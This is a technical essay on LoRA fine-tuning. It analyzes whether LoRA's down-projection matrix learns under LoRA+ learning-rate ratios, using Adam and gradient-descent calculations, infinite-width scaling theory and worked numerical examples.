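# LoRA+ learning-rate ratios and whether LoRA's down-projection matrix learns

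## LoRA's two matrices and three meanings of "A has learned"

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a way of fine-tuning a large neural network with fewer computing resources. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model a little further on a smaller, more specific dataset. LoRA leaves the model's large weight matrices unchanged and adds a correction, made from two thin matrices, A and B, to each chosen one. Training changes only A and B. Usually, A starts as random numbers, B starts at zero, and both train at the same learning rate, which controls how far a weight moves in one training step.

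*LoRA+* (Hayou, Ghosh and Yu, 2024) proposed giving B a higher learning rate than A. The ratio of B's rate to A's, written λ, is 1 in standard LoRA and above 1 in LoRA+. Changing λ may make A move measurably away from its random initialization, or A may stay close to it while B learns the task. The answer depends on how we define movement, and there are at least three reasonable definitions.

### The adapter and its two possible starts

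Take one pretrained weight matrix W* that turns n input numbers into n output numbers. LoRA replaces it with

W = W* + (α/r)BA

Here A has r rows and n columns, and B has n rows and r columns, so BA has the same n × n shape as W*. The width n is often in the thousands, and the rank r is often 8 to 64. The person training the model picks the constant α in advance. With n = 4096 and r = 8, W* has about 16.8 million entries, while A and B together have 65,536.

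A is the down-projection: it turns the layer's input x into r numbers, Ax. B, the up-projection, turns those r numbers into a change in the layer's output. A toy case with n = 3, r = 1 and α = 1:

A = (0.6, −0.2, 0.4), B = (0.5, 0, −1)ᵀ, x = (1, 2, 1)ᵀ

Ax is 0.6 − 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.6, and the adapter adds 0.6 × B = (0.3, 0, −0.6) to the output. The input (1, 3, 0) gives Ax = 0, so the adapter does nothing to it, whatever B contains. Zhu, Greenewald and colleagues (2024), in *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models*, describe the division of labour this way: A extracts features from the input and B uses them to produce the output. (The letters are not universal. He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, swap them.)

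Fine-tuning should begin from the pretrained model, so BA has to be zero at the start. A simple way to arrange this is to set one factor to zero and fill the other with random numbers. The standard choice is the random-A start, where B is zero, and the random-B start reverses the roles. Hayou and colleagues label the pair Init[1] and Init[2] in *LoRA+*, and Init[A] and Init[B] in a later paper by Hayou, Ghosh and Yu (2024), *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics*. The question of whether A has left its random start only arises for the random-A start, because under the random-B start A begins at zero and everything in it at the end came from training. Another scheme, in *Beyond Zero Initialization* (2025), starts both factors at random values and subtracts their initial product from the pretrained weights.

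### A's first steps under gradient descent and under Adam

Setting both factors to zero would stop training before it began, and the gradients show why. A gradient gives, for each weight, how fast the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) rises as that weight rises. Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's n outputs. For a single input x, the chain rule gives

gradient of B = (α/r) g (Ax)ᵀ

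gradient of A = (α/r) (Bᵀg) xᵀ

Each factor's gradient contains the other factor, so if both start at zero, both gradients are zero and neither factor ever changes. When A starts random and B starts at zero, B has a nonzero gradient at the first step, but A's gradient is zero because it is proportional to B. *Rethinking Adapter Placement* (2026) derives the same two formulas and starting values in a lemma.

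How A and B change from here depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into steps. Plain gradient descent moves each weight by the learning rate times its gradient. In the toy case, B starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.01 and g = (1, −2, 0.5)ᵀ, which for simplicity we hold fixed for two steps. After the first step, B is (−0.006, 0.012, −0.003)ᵀ and A is unchanged. At the second step, Bᵀg is −0.0315, and the entries of A move by 0.0003 to 0.0006. Those entries are 0.2 to 0.6 in size, so A has barely changed. Its updates get larger only as B grows.

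Most people train LoRA with Adam, though, and Adam behaves differently. It keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient (m) and one of the squared gradient (v), corrects both for having started at zero, and moves the weight by

learning rate × m / (√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny number, 10⁻⁸ by default, that prevents division by zero. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, point out that multiplying every gradient by a constant multiplies m and √v alike, so the constant cancels. The step is then roughly bounded by the learning rate, however small the gradient.

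In the toy case, Adam's first step moves every entry of B by 0.01 and leaves A unchanged, because A's gradient is zero and zero divided by ε is zero. At the second step, A has a small nonzero gradient. With the default averaging constants, m/√v is about 0.74, so every entry of A moves by about 0.0074, more than ten times as far as under gradient descent. If g had been a thousand times smaller, Adam would have moved A by the same 0.0074, but gradient descent would have moved it a million times less, because g enters its update to A twice, once through B and once directly.

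So it is wrong to argue that A stays put because its gradient is small, at least for a model trained with Adam. This has two limits. First, if A's gradient entries fall to around 10⁻⁸ or below, ε dominates the denominator and the steps shrink. Second, and more important in practice, the ratio m/√v is near 1 only when successive gradients agree. When they keep changing sign, m averages towards zero and the remaining steps partly cancel. Adam's learning rate is therefore a good guide to how far A can move, but A may actually move much less.

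### Growth with width

Much of the theory about LoRA's learning rates concerns what happens as networks get wider, and it uses the Greek letter Θ (theta) to describe how quantities scale with the width n. A quantity is Θ(n) if it grows in proportion to n, up to constant factors, so doubling n roughly doubles it. It is Θ(n^(−1/2)) if it shrinks like 1/√n, so quadrupling n roughly halves it. It is Θ(1) if it stays between two fixed positive bounds however large n gets. The related symbols O and Ω mean "grows at most this fast" and "grows at least this fast". Because the notation drops constants, it describes a trend across widths but doesn't give the quantity's size in any particular network.

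Each entry of Ax is a sum of n products, each an entry of A times an entry of x. When the products have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the sum is about √n times the size of a typical product. When they all have the same sign, the sum is n times that size. The random-A start draws A's entries with random signs and size Θ(n^(−1/2)), meaning a variance of Θ(1/n), so that the entries of Ax have size √n × 1/√n = Θ(1) and don't grow with the network's width. Under the random-B start, B's entries can be Θ(1) because each output sums only r products and r stays fixed.

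A's gradient is a multiple of the input x, so a training step on A tends to line up with the input that produced it. The signs of the n small changes are then not random, and the changes add up instead of cancelling.

### Three things that can change

The most literal reading of "A has learned" is that its entries have moved. Write A₀ for the matrix at the start and Aₜ for the matrix after t steps. The displacement of A is

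displacement = ‖Aₜ − A₀‖ / ‖A₀‖

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Zero means no movement. If training had replaced A with an unrelated random matrix of the same size, the displacement would be about 1.4.

A second reading looks at what A does to data. Collect real inputs to the layer as the columns of a matrix X. The feature change is

feature change = ‖AₜX − A₀X‖ / ‖A₀X‖

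or how much A's output on those inputs differs from what the initial A would have given. The quantity AX is what Hayou and colleagues track as a LoRA feature. X has to be the same in both terms, since adapters in earlier layers also alter what reaches this one.

The two measures can differ greatly. Let n = 4096 and r = 1, let A₀ have random entries of size 1/64, and let x have entries of +1 and −1, so that Ax is about 1 in size. Suppose one step moves every entry of A by 0.0001, a typical learning rate, in the direction that matches the sign of the corresponding entry of x. The displacement is 0.0001 × 64, or about 0.6%. The output Ax changes by 0.0001 × 4096, or about 0.41, so the feature change is about 41%, which is larger than the displacement by a factor of √n. Someone comparing the two matrices entry by entry would see almost no change. This is an extreme case, because real batches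 contain many different inputs and no single step can line up with all of them, but it shows that A can move very little and still produce substantially different features.

A large displacement can also leave the features unchanged. Suppose A goes from (1, 1) to (1.5, 0.5), and every input to the layer has two equal entries. The displacement is 50%, but the feature change is zero.

In the third sense, A has learned if its change helped the model. This can't be determined from A alone. It requires a comparison, and two natural ones are easy to confuse. One is to restore A₀, keep the trained B, and measure how much performance drops. The other is to train a new adapter with A fixed from the start and check whether it reaches the same quality. Performance can drop a lot in the first test even if the new adapter does well in the second, because the original B was trained on Aₜ's outputs, not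 A₀'s.

Zhu and colleagues describe a case in which A's features can change without becoming more useful than random ones. If the inputs to a layer vary in only r independent directions, the A in any trained pair A and B can be replaced with a random matrix Q that has orthonormal rows. Some other B will then make the adapter's output identical on every such input, because Q's r outputs preserve all the information in r-dimensional data and the new B can compensate for the change from A to Q. Training may therefore have moved A a long way and completely changed its outputs, yet given the adapter nothing that a random matrix could not. Real inputs don't fit this assumption exactly, so experiments are needed to show how close practice comes to this case.

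### Adapter weights as evidence

These distinctions matter because people have started to examine the weights of their adapters as well as run them. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (2026) compares two groups of adapters trained with identical settings on opposed preferences, and the main axis of variation in their weight changes separates the groups perfectly. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) looks for hidden concepts in image-generator adapters by using the input directions to which BA responds most strongly.

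Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, rely on A most directly. They trained a rank-1 adapter on 1,000 reasoning traces, and it recovered 73 to 90% of the benchmark gain from full fine-tuning of a 32-billion-parameter model. At rank 1, Ax is a single number for each token (a word or piece of a word) at each adapted matrix. The team looked for text that made this number large. One direction responded consistently to the word "Wait". Overall, the directions were about as interpretable as the base model's own neurons, and more of them responded to features such as mathematical symbols and reasoning discourse.

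That is suggestive, but the comparison was with neurons, not with the same A vectors before training. A random direction also has a value at every token, and some text will always make that value large. Attempts to steer the model along the trained directions were also inconclusive. Running the same procedure on A₀ would show how much of the interpretable structure came from training.

A direction in A may come from the random seed rather than from training. If A has 8 random rows in a 4096-dimensional space, they span very little of it, and the combination of rows closest to any direction chosen in advance has a cosine of about 0.04 with that direction, where 1 is a perfect match. *Stochastic Projections and Rank-Aware Learning Rates for Federated LoRA* (2026) takes from earlier work the premise that A stays close to its initial value. If so, the seed largely determines which inputs the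 adapter can respond to, and most of the evidence about training is in B.

There is a separate problem with reading A, which would exist even if A moved a great deal. Take any invertible r × r matrix G, replace B with BG and A with G⁻¹A, and the product is unchanged:

(BG)(G⁻¹A) = BA

The model behaves identically, even though every entry of A may be different. Halving A and doubling B in the toy case leaves the output at (0.3, 0, −0.6), but the measured displacement of A becomes 50% even if training never changed it. *GPart* (2026) notes more generally that any norm or distance computed on one factor alone changes under such a rescaling. The r rows of A also don't correspond to fixed components of the adapter. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, proves that, depending on G, deleting one "component" of the same adapter can change BA by as little as its smallest nonzero singular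 value or by an arbitrarily large amount.

The entries of A therefore have no unique meaning by themselves. Displacement is meaningful only when the factors are as training left them and are compared with their initial values from the same run. Rebalancing or refactoring an adapter before sharing it makes that comparison invalid.

G does not change the row space of A, the set of all input directions that can be built by combining its rows, because it only recombines those rows. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) removes the ambiguity by computing the singular value decomposition of BA, which breaks the product into matched input directions, output directions and strengths that do not depend on G. A classifier using this decomposition predicted the facial attributes in an image adapter's training data with a macro-F1 score (an accuracy measure that weights every attribute equally) of 50%,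 against 6 to 16% for models fed the raw factors. Raw factors already did well on a different task, predicting an adapter's test accuracy. But the decomposition does not remove the dependence on the random seed. Its input directions are combinations of A's rows, so if those rows are still random, each direction is a learned combination of random vectors.

Rescaling also affects how to interpret the learning-rate ratio λ. Suppose A's random start is made four times larger and both factors are trained with Adam at the same rate η, without weight decay (a routine shrinking of the weights). Ignoring ε, the model at every step is the same as if A had kept its original start and trained at η/4 while B trained at 4η, which is a ratio of 16. A's displacement relative to its starting size is the same in both descriptions. We can therefore predict little about how far A will move, relative to its starting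 size, from λ without also knowing that size.

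## What infinite-width theory proves about equal learning rates

The case for LoRA+ rests on how A and B behave as the width n goes to infinity. Hayou and colleagues analyze this limit twice, first for a tiny model trained by gradient descent and then for general networks trained by Adam. They conclude both times that equal learning rates are inefficient, but for different reasons and with different implications for A.

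### A one-output model under gradient descent

The tiny model is

f(x) = (W* + b aᵀ)x

The model has n inputs, one output and rank 1, so A is a single row aᵀ and B is a single number b. It is trained on one example (x, y), where the entries of x have size Θ(1), with loss ½(f(x) − y)². Since W* never changes, we can subtract its output from the target and treat W* as zero.

Write U for the error f(x) − y. A gradient step at rate η changes b by −ηU(aᵀx) and changes a by −ηUbx. If we multiply the new b by the new aᵀx and subtract the old output, three terms remain:

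Δf = −ηb²‖x‖²U − η(aᵀx)²U + η²b(aᵀx)‖x‖²U²

The term with b² is A's contribution, which is what we would get from updating a alone. The term with (aᵀx)² is B's contribution, from updating b alone. The last term comes from updating both together, and its size is constant whenever both contributions and the output have constant size.

Hayou and colleagues call learning efficient when the contributions of A and B both stay Θ(1) as the network widens. If A's contribution shrinks to zero, a wide enough model behaves as though A were fixed and only B were training.

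To find out whether any learning rate achieves this, they track powers of n. Let η be of order n^c, and write γ[v] for the exponent of any other quantity v. The squared length ‖x‖² is a sum of n terms of constant size, so its exponent is 1. Efficient learning then requires

c + 2γ[b] + 1 = 0 (A's contribution is constant)

c + 2γ[aᵀx] = 0 (B's contribution is constant)

γ[b] + γ[aᵀx] = 0 (the output is constant)

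If we add the conditions on the two contributions and apply the condition on the output, we get 2c + 1 = 0. The only candidate is therefore a learning rate of order n^(−1/2), with b of order n^(−1/4) and aᵀx of order n^(1/4).

The random-A start does not lead there. At the start, b is zero and aᵀx is of order 1. The first step makes b of order n^(−1/2). Each later step adds an amount of order n^(−1/2) to b and an amount of order n^(−1/2) × n^(−1/2) × n = 1 to aᵀx. After any fixed number of steps, b is therefore still of order n^(−1/2) and aᵀx is still of order 1, so the output is of order n^(−1/2) when it should be of order 1. The random-B start fails in the opposite direction. There b begins at order 1, one step pushes aᵀx up to order n^(1/2), and the output diverges as n grows. Proposition 1 of the LoRA+ paper states that no single learning rate makes gradient descent efficient from either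 start.

Proposition 1 does not by itself mean that A falls behind B, because that happens only at learning rates smaller than n^(−1/2). At a rate of n^(−1/2), both factors' contributions are of order n^(−1/2), so A and B learn too slowly to the same degree. At a smaller rate n^c, with c below −1/2, b is of order n^c, which makes A's contribution of order n^(3c+1) and B's of order n^c. The ratio of A's contribution to B's, n^(2c+1), then goes to zero as n grows.

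For example, let n = 4096, let every entry of x be +1 or −1, and let aᵀx start at 1 with a target of y = 1. At a learning rate of 1/64, which is n^(−1/2), A and B each contribute about 0.015 at the second step. At a rate of 1/4096, B contributes about 0.00024 and A roughly four thousand times less, so for the first few steps the model behaves as if A were frozen. It has also learned almost nothing by then, because B's contribution is tiny too.

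### Adam and the condition on A's output

Each Adam step changes each entry of A by roughly A's learning rate, η_A, and each entry of B by roughly η_B, however small the gradients are. Hayou and colleagues model this by assuming that the gradient entries are of size Θ(1) after Adam processes them.

They also assume that A's update aligns with the layer's input x, so that their product is of order n. To justify this, they use a simplified Adam without momentum, which changes every weight by the learning rate in a direction set by the sign of its gradient. The gradient of A is a column of r numbers times the row xᵀ, so the matrix of its signs is the column's signs times the signs of xᵀ. Multiplying the signs of xᵀ by x gives the sum of the absolute values of x's entries, which is of order n because no term is negative. They argue that ordinary Adam should behave similarly as long as its averaging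 roughly preserves those signs.

After a fixed number of steps from a random-A start, B's entries are of order η_B, and A's output Ax is of order 1 or η_A n, whichever is larger. The order of Ax does not depend on η_B because Adam divides out the factor of B in A's gradient.

The contributions follow directly:

A's contribution: η_A × η_B × n

B's contribution: η_B × (size of Ax)

Equal learning rates of order n^(−1/2) satisfy every condition that gradient descent failed. A's contribution is of order n^(−1/2) × n^(−1/2) × n = 1. A's output is of order n^(1/2), so B's contribution is of order n^(−1/2) × n^(1/2) = 1. The adapter's output is also of order 1.

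Theorem 1 of the LoRA+ paper nevertheless states that efficiency is impossible under Adam with equal rates. This follows from the paper's definition of stability, which requires both Ax, the output of A, and the adapter's output to stay bounded. An Ax of order n^(1/2) violates that requirement. In a footnote, Hayou and colleagues acknowledge that the definition could omit Ax. They include it because scaling A up and B down by the same factor leaves BA unchanged, and they want to exclude solutions that exploit this.

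In their later paper on initialization, Hayou and colleagues drop the requirement that Ax stay bounded and define training as stable if the layer's input and the adapter's output stay bounded. Under this definition, equal learning rates with a random-A start are stable up to order n^(−1/2), and efficient at exactly that order. The impossibility in Theorem 1 therefore depends on counting a growing Ax as a failure. Ax breaks the original bound because training changes it so much, so the theorem does not show that A fails to learn.

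Ax starts to grow once the equal rate exceeds order 1/n. The initialization paper calls this growth internal instability and warns that it could cause numerical problems in very wide networks. It therefore predicts that the best practical rate lies between 1/n and n^(−1/2), where learning is somewhat slower but Ax grows less.

The paper's illustration of this compromise contains an arithmetic error. For a learning rate of order n^(−0.7), the paper gives an adapter output of order n^(−0.3), or about 0.08 at n = 4096. By its own recursion, B is of order n^(−0.7) and Ax is of order n^(0.3), so the output is of order n^(−0.4), or about 0.036. The output still vanishes slowly with width, but somewhat faster than the paper suggests.

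### When A is under-trained

The table gives orders of magnitude after a fixed number of steps (two or more) when A is initialized randomly. It lists the two contributions, along with the feature change and the displacement of A, which follow from the same calculation. An entry of 1 means the size does not depend on width.

| Optimizer and rates | A's contribution | B's contribution | Feature change of A | Displacement of A |
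|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, both n^(−1/2) | 1 | 1 | n^(1/2) | 1 |
| Adam, both n^(−1) | n^(−1) | n^(−1) | 1 | n^(−1/2) |
| Adam, both n^(−3/2) | n^(−2) | n^(−3/2) | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1) |
| Adam, A at n^(−1), B at 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | n^(−1/2) |
| Gradient descent, both n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/2) | 1 | n^(−1/2) |
| Gradient descent, both n^(−1) | n^(−2) | n^(−1) | n^(−1) | n^(−3/2) |
| Gradient descent, both n^(−3/2) | n^(−7/2) | n^(−3/2) | n^(−2) | n^(−5/2) |
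| Gradient descent, A at n^(−1), B at 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | n^(−1/2) |

A is therefore "under-trained", in the sense that its contribution vanishes faster than B's, in two cases, gradient descent at equal rates below order n^(−1/2) and Adam at equal rates below order 1/n. For Adam at equal rates between 1/n and n^(−1/2), the two contributions keep the same order at every width. *Stable-LoRA* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which also lets A's output grow, gives the same 1/n threshold.

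In every equal-rate row where A lags behind B, B's contribution also vanishes. So at fixed rank, the theory has no case where equal rates let B learn the task while A stays at its random start. Unequal rates can produce this result. If B's rate stays at order 1 and A's rate falls below order 1/n, B's contribution stays constant while A's goes to zero. With these rates, the ratio λ grows faster than n, so A freezes when LoRA+'s ratio is set too high.

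With Adam at equal learning rates of 1/n, the displacement goes to zero as n grows, while the feature change stays of order 1.

### What LoRA+ prescribes

To fix this, LoRA+ uses a learning rate of order 1/n for A and order 1 for B. In the one-output model, the exponents of the two rates must sum to −1 for both contributions to stay constant, and the random initialization of A determines the split. Since aᵀx starts at order 1 and must stay there, b must reach order 1 for the output to be of order 1. That requires a rate of order 1 for B, which leaves order 1/n for A. Hayou and colleagues show in Proposition 2 that these rates make gradient descent efficient, and Theorem 1 gives the same rates for Adam.

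The ideal ratio is thus proportional to the width n, but the theory doesn't determine the constant of proportionality. In practice, LoRA+ fixes the ratio λ at some value above 1 and tunes only A's learning rate, which takes no more work than tuning standard LoRA. In the paper's tests, the best ratios were roughly 2 to 16 on models with widths from about 700 to 4,000.

In the scaling theory for Adam, LoRA+ makes A move less than it does under equal rates of n^(−1/2), the only equal-rate choice that is efficient. LoRA+ raises B's rate by a factor of √n and lowers A's by the same factor. As a result, A's feature change falls from order √n to order 1, and its displacement falls from order 1 to order n^(−1/2). Raising λ by increasing B's rate alone does not change the order of either quantity, because over a fixed number of steps A's movement depends only on A's rate.

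Multiplying A by √n and dividing B by √n turns the LoRA+ rates into equal rates of n^(−1/2) and increases A's starting entries from order n^(−1/2) to order 1. LoRA+ is therefore equivalent to training at equal rates of n^(−1/2) from a random A that is √n times larger than usual. The trained part of A has the same order with either starting size, but under LoRA+ the random part is large enough to have a comparable effect.

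The effect appears in BA₀x, the part of the adapter's output that passes through A's original random entries. This term is of order 1 with the LoRA+ rates, but with equal rates of n^(−1/2) it is of order n^(−1/2) and shrinks as the network widens. *Rethinking LoRA Initialization for Robust Asymmetric Learning Rates* (2026) identifies a related problem. When A starts with the standard random entries, a higher rate for B amplifies both the useful signal and a noise term that depends on the initialization, and the choice of ratio becomes brittle. The paper proposes an initialization that suppresses the noise while keeping the LoRA+ scaling.

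### The random-B start

If B starts random and A starts at zero, B's entries are of order 1 from the beginning, so the adapter's output is of order ηn after A's first step. The output stays bounded only if the shared learning rate η is at most of order 1/n. At that rate, A's contribution is of order 1, but B's is of order 1/n. Hayou and colleagues conclude that in the infinite-width limit only A learns, while B stays at its random initial values. A's output stays bounded, so there is no internal instability.

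They checked these predictions on a small synthetic network with rank-4 adapters, at widths from 128 to 8,192. From a width of about 512 upwards, the best equal rate was larger for the random-A start than for the random-B start. At width 8,192, the best rate for the random-A start fell between the two theoretical trends, consistent with the expected compromise. The random-A start also gave a much larger output from A and a lower training loss than the random-B start. The larger output matches the internal instability in the theory and is evidence that A's features had changed a great deal in the better-performing model.

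Results on language models matched the prediction less consistently. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a text model of width 1,024, on MNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another. The best learning rate was 8 × 10⁻⁵ with the random-A start, eight times the best rate with the random-B start, and accuracy was 90.69% against 89.47%. On QNLI, a question-answering task, the random-A start was again more accurate, but the best rates were identical. Among the rates they tried, the best was also the same for both starts when they fine-tuned Llama-7b on a set of instructions. They suggest that the width may have been too small, or that the unknown constants may differ between the two starts. Either could be true, but such explanations also make the prediction hard to refute at any one width.

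### Letting the rank grow

The results above keep the rank r fixed while n grows. In *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026) let both grow, with r no larger than n. Their result, which they call maximal-update adaptation, is that the learning rate should be as large as possible without making the adapter's output grow without bound. They train both factors at the same learning rate and replace Adam with its sign-based version.

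For the random-A start, they find that the learning rate should scale as n^(−1/2) when the multiplier on BA is 1/r, and as n^(−1/2) r^(−1/2) when the multiplier is constant. At these rates, B's contribution is of order 1, but A's is of order r^(−1/2), so it vanishes as the rank grows. They conclude that the adapter increasingly behaves as if A were fixed at its initial value. If correct, this would be a stronger argument that A barely learns than anything in LoRA+, because A's contribution shrinks even though B still learns at full strength.

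The factor r^(−1/2) comes from how the r rows of A combine. When B is updated, the r products all have the same sign, so their sum is of order r. When A is updated, Chen and colleagues treat the entries of B as random and independent of the current gradient, so the r products have random signs and mostly cancel, leaving a sum of order √r.

That independence is doubtful, because B starts at zero and consists entirely of earlier gradient steps. In the paper's setting of one example and sign-based updates, the first step sets B to −η sign(g) sign(A₀x)ᵀ, where g is the gradient with respect to the layer's output. If g keeps its signs at the next step, the update to A moves every entry of Ax further from zero. Multiplying that change by B adds r products of the same sign, which gives a total of order r. A's contribution then has the same order as B's, and the r^(−1/2) disappears. Real training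 has many examples and changing gradients, so A's contribution may fall between the two estimates, but the derivation doesn't establish that A's share vanishes.

The description of A as effectively fixed also fits poorly with another of their results. At the prescribed rate with a 1/r multiplier, A's output Ax grows as n^(1/2), while the initial A's output is of order 1, so almost all of Ax must come from training.

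Their experiments don't show whether A contributes as much to the adapter's update as B or far less. The team swept learning rates and ranks for language, vision and image-generation models, and the best learning rates followed the predicted trends with rank reasonably well. But the prediction depends only on the largest term in the update, and B's term has the same order in both cases, so both lead to the same learning-rate rule.

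For the random-B start with a constant multiplier, A's contribution is of order 1 and B's is of order r/n, so B is the factor that stays near its start unless the rank is comparable to the width. With a 1/r multiplier the balance changes at a rank of about √n, or 64 when n = 4096. Below it A dominates, and above it B does. (The constants are unknown here as well, so 64 is only indicative.)

### Objections to reasoning from infinite width

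Hayou and colleagues describe their general results as having a "physics level of rigor", meaning they omit technical assumptions a full proof would need. They also simplify the setup substantially by using a single training example, so an update to A can line up perfectly with that example's input, which isn't possible with a varied batch. They train only one adapted layer, so its input never changes, whereas in practice people adapt many layers together.

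The missing constants also make it hard to apply the theory when fine-tuning a particular model. At n = 4096, a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ equals both 0.41/n and 0.0064/√n. The theory doesn't determine which description is right, so we can't use the table to tell whether A is under-trained in a real training run.

The definition of learning is also narrow. Hayou and colleagues note that they measure feature learning only by the size of the updates, without reference to the data, so they cannot draw conclusions about generalization. If A's contribution stays at order 1, A has changed the adapter's output, but this kind of theory doesn't address the third question about A, which is whether the change was useful.

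There is also evidence that infinite-width theory can misjudge ordinary networks. For networks with standard initialization and one learning rate, existing theory predicted instability at rates above order 1/n and no feature learning at or below it. In practice, such networks train stably and learn features, and their best learning rates often fall only about as fast as n^(−1/2). *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (Haas, Bordt and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) traces much of the discrepancy to the loss function. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, the network's raw output scores can grow with width without harming training, because the gradient depends on the bounded probabilities computed from those scores. Theorists had classed this regime as unstable and set it aside. The regime doesn't exist under squared error, the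 loss used in the one-output LoRA model.

Their results concern full networks, so they apply to LoRA only by analogy. The analogy is close, because Theorem 1 of LoRA+ also excludes a workable regime on the grounds that one internal quantity grows with width. Haas and colleagues also found that the best exponent depends on details of the architecture. In language models trained with Adam, removing the trainable parameters of the normalization layers moved it from about −1/2 towards −1. However, their measurements favour the directional assumption behind Theorem 1. The alignment between weight updates and incoming activations weakened during training but barely depended on width, even after about 2,000 batches.

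I think the most consequential restriction for A is the fixed number of steps.

Theorists hold the number of training steps constant while n grows, but people train until the loss stops improving, so a small learning rate means more steps. In the one-output model with n = 4096 and an equal rate of 1/128, gradient descent reaches 99% of the target in nine steps. By then b is about 1/8 and aᵀx has grown from 1 to about 8. These values match n^(−1/4) and n^(1/4), the scalings that the exponent equations require and that a fixed number of steps could not reach. At a rate of 1/4096, where A looked frozen at first, the same fit takes a little over 300 steps, and aᵀx again ends near 8.

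The final value of aᵀx in this model depends on the ratio of the two rates and hardly at all on their size. Call it p. As long as the steps are small, training until f(x) = 1 gives

p⁴ − p² = n/λ under gradient descent

p² − p = n/λ under sign-based Adam

With n = 4096 and Adam, A's output grows about 64-fold at λ = 1, about 16-fold at λ = 16 and 1.6-fold at λ = 4096. Under gradient descent, the factors are about 8, 4 and 1.3. A higher ratio lets B reach the target sooner, so A has less time to change.

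Xu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of LoRA*, reach a compatible result without an infinite-width limit. They study equal rates and continuous-time gradient descent on a matrix factorization problem, where the new task differs from the old one by a rank-one matrix and A's random initial values are small. In the first phase of training, while the adapter weights are still small, the leading direction of A and B together turns towards the direction the new task requires. In the second, the loss falls quickly. Smaller initial values give closer alignment and a lower final loss, but make the first phase modestly longer. The proof assumes that pretraining solved the old task perfectly and that the two tasks share their singular directions, which real fine-tuning doesn't guarantee. Under those assumptions, equal learning rates don't prevent A from learning the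 task. Because shrinking A's initial values is equivalent to lowering λ, the result also agrees with the one-output model, in which A learns most when the ratio is low.

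## How far a given ratio moves A: calculation from step sizes

To calculate how far A moves in a particular run, we need the actual learning rates, the size of A's initial entries and some idea of how consistently Adam's steps point the same way. Scaling laws don't determine whether A moves by 2% or 200%.

### One step, two measures

Let σ be the typical size of A's initial entries and η_A its learning rate. A full-sized Adam step changes each of A's rn entries by η_A. The change therefore has Frobenius norm η_A√(rn), against σ√(rn) for the start, and

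displacement after one step = η_A / σ

Now take an input x with entries of size about 1. The random start gives the entries of A₀x a typical size of σ√n, while a step that follows the signs of x changes them by η_A n. Dividing the change by the start gives

feature change after one step = √n × η_A / σ

When σ is of order n^(−1/2), these two formulas give the same orders as earlier for Adam. Displacement shrinks like n^(−1/2) under the LoRA+ rates and stays constant under equal rates of n^(−1/2). Hayou and colleagues state the sizes of the initial entries and updates, but they track features rather than displacement. The displacement result follows from their scalings and is not a theorem they published.

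### A layer of width 4,096

A common initialization draws A's entries uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n. At n = 4096, the limits are ±0.0156 and the standard deviation is 0.0090. With an Adam learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, one full step moves each entry by about 2.2% of that standard deviation.

The same step can greatly change A's output. If the entries of x are +1 and −1, each entry of Ax starts at about 0.58 in size and changes by 0.82, a feature change of about 140%. The feature change is about 113% if the entries of x follow a bell-shaped distribution, and lower still if a few entries are much larger than the rest.

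The table repeats the calculation at other widths, starting from the same rate at n = 4096 and scaling it in the two ways from the theory.

| Width | Displacement, rate ∝ 1/n | Feature change, rate ∝ 1/n | Displacement, rate ∝ 1/√n | Feature change, rate ∝ 1/√n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 4.4% | 140% | 2.2% | 70% |
| 4,096 | 2.2% | 140% | 2.2% | 140% |
| 16,384 | 1.1% | 140% | 2.2% | 280% |

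A different matrix norm would not remove the gap between the two measures. *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (2023) recommends measuring updates by the spectral norm, which is the most a matrix can stretch a unit vector. The choice of norm matters a lot for a square layer, because a random matrix spreads its size over many directions and an update concentrates it in a few. But A has only r rows, so the initial A can spread its size over at most r directions. With r = 8, the 2.2% becomes about 6% in the spectral norm, still far below 140%. A₀x is small because A's random rows are nearly perpendicular to the input, and no norm of A alone can measure that.

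The 140% figure is close to an upper limit because it assumes that the step responds to only one input. If a batch contains N unrelated inputs with equal influence on the gradient, the step's alignment with each one falls by a factor of about √N. With N = 100, the feature change on each input is about 11%, and with N in the several thousands it is little larger than the 2.2% displacement. For an input unrelated to the batch, the expected feature change equals the displacement.

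Real inputs are related, though. *Training Neural Networks at Any Scale* (2025) reports that gradients stay concentrated in a few directions even at large batch sizes, which should preserve some of the alignment. *Rethinking LoRA Initialization for Robust Asymmetric Learning Rates* measured the alignment in minibatches and found that it varied with the module and training stage, so the paper does not assume that alignment holds in general.

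At a learning rate of σ/√n, about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ in this layer, one perfectly aligned step changes A's output by as much as its initial size. This is close to the rates people use. Wu and colleagues argue that practical learning rates are usually too small for the learned part of A's output to match the initial part. Whether they are right at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ depends almost entirely on the alignment. In fine-tuning runs on Llama 3.2-1B and Llama 3-8B, *Rethinking LoRA Initialization for Robust Asymmetric Learning Rates* found that the part of the adapter's output passing through the initial A was larger than the learned part. With this example's learning rate and perfect alignment, the learned part would have become the larger one within a few steps.

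### How many steps to transform A

Dividing σ by η_A gives A's timescale, the number of full steps in a consistent direction after which its displacement reaches 100% of σ. In the example, this is about 45 steps.

If each entry's steps instead have random signs, the distance grows only with the square root of the number of steps, and reaching 100% takes about 45², or roughly 2,000, steps. Adam's momentum hardly affects this estimate. When gradients have random signs, momentum shrinks each step to about 0.23 of the learning rate but also makes neighbouring steps point the same way, and these effects roughly cancel.

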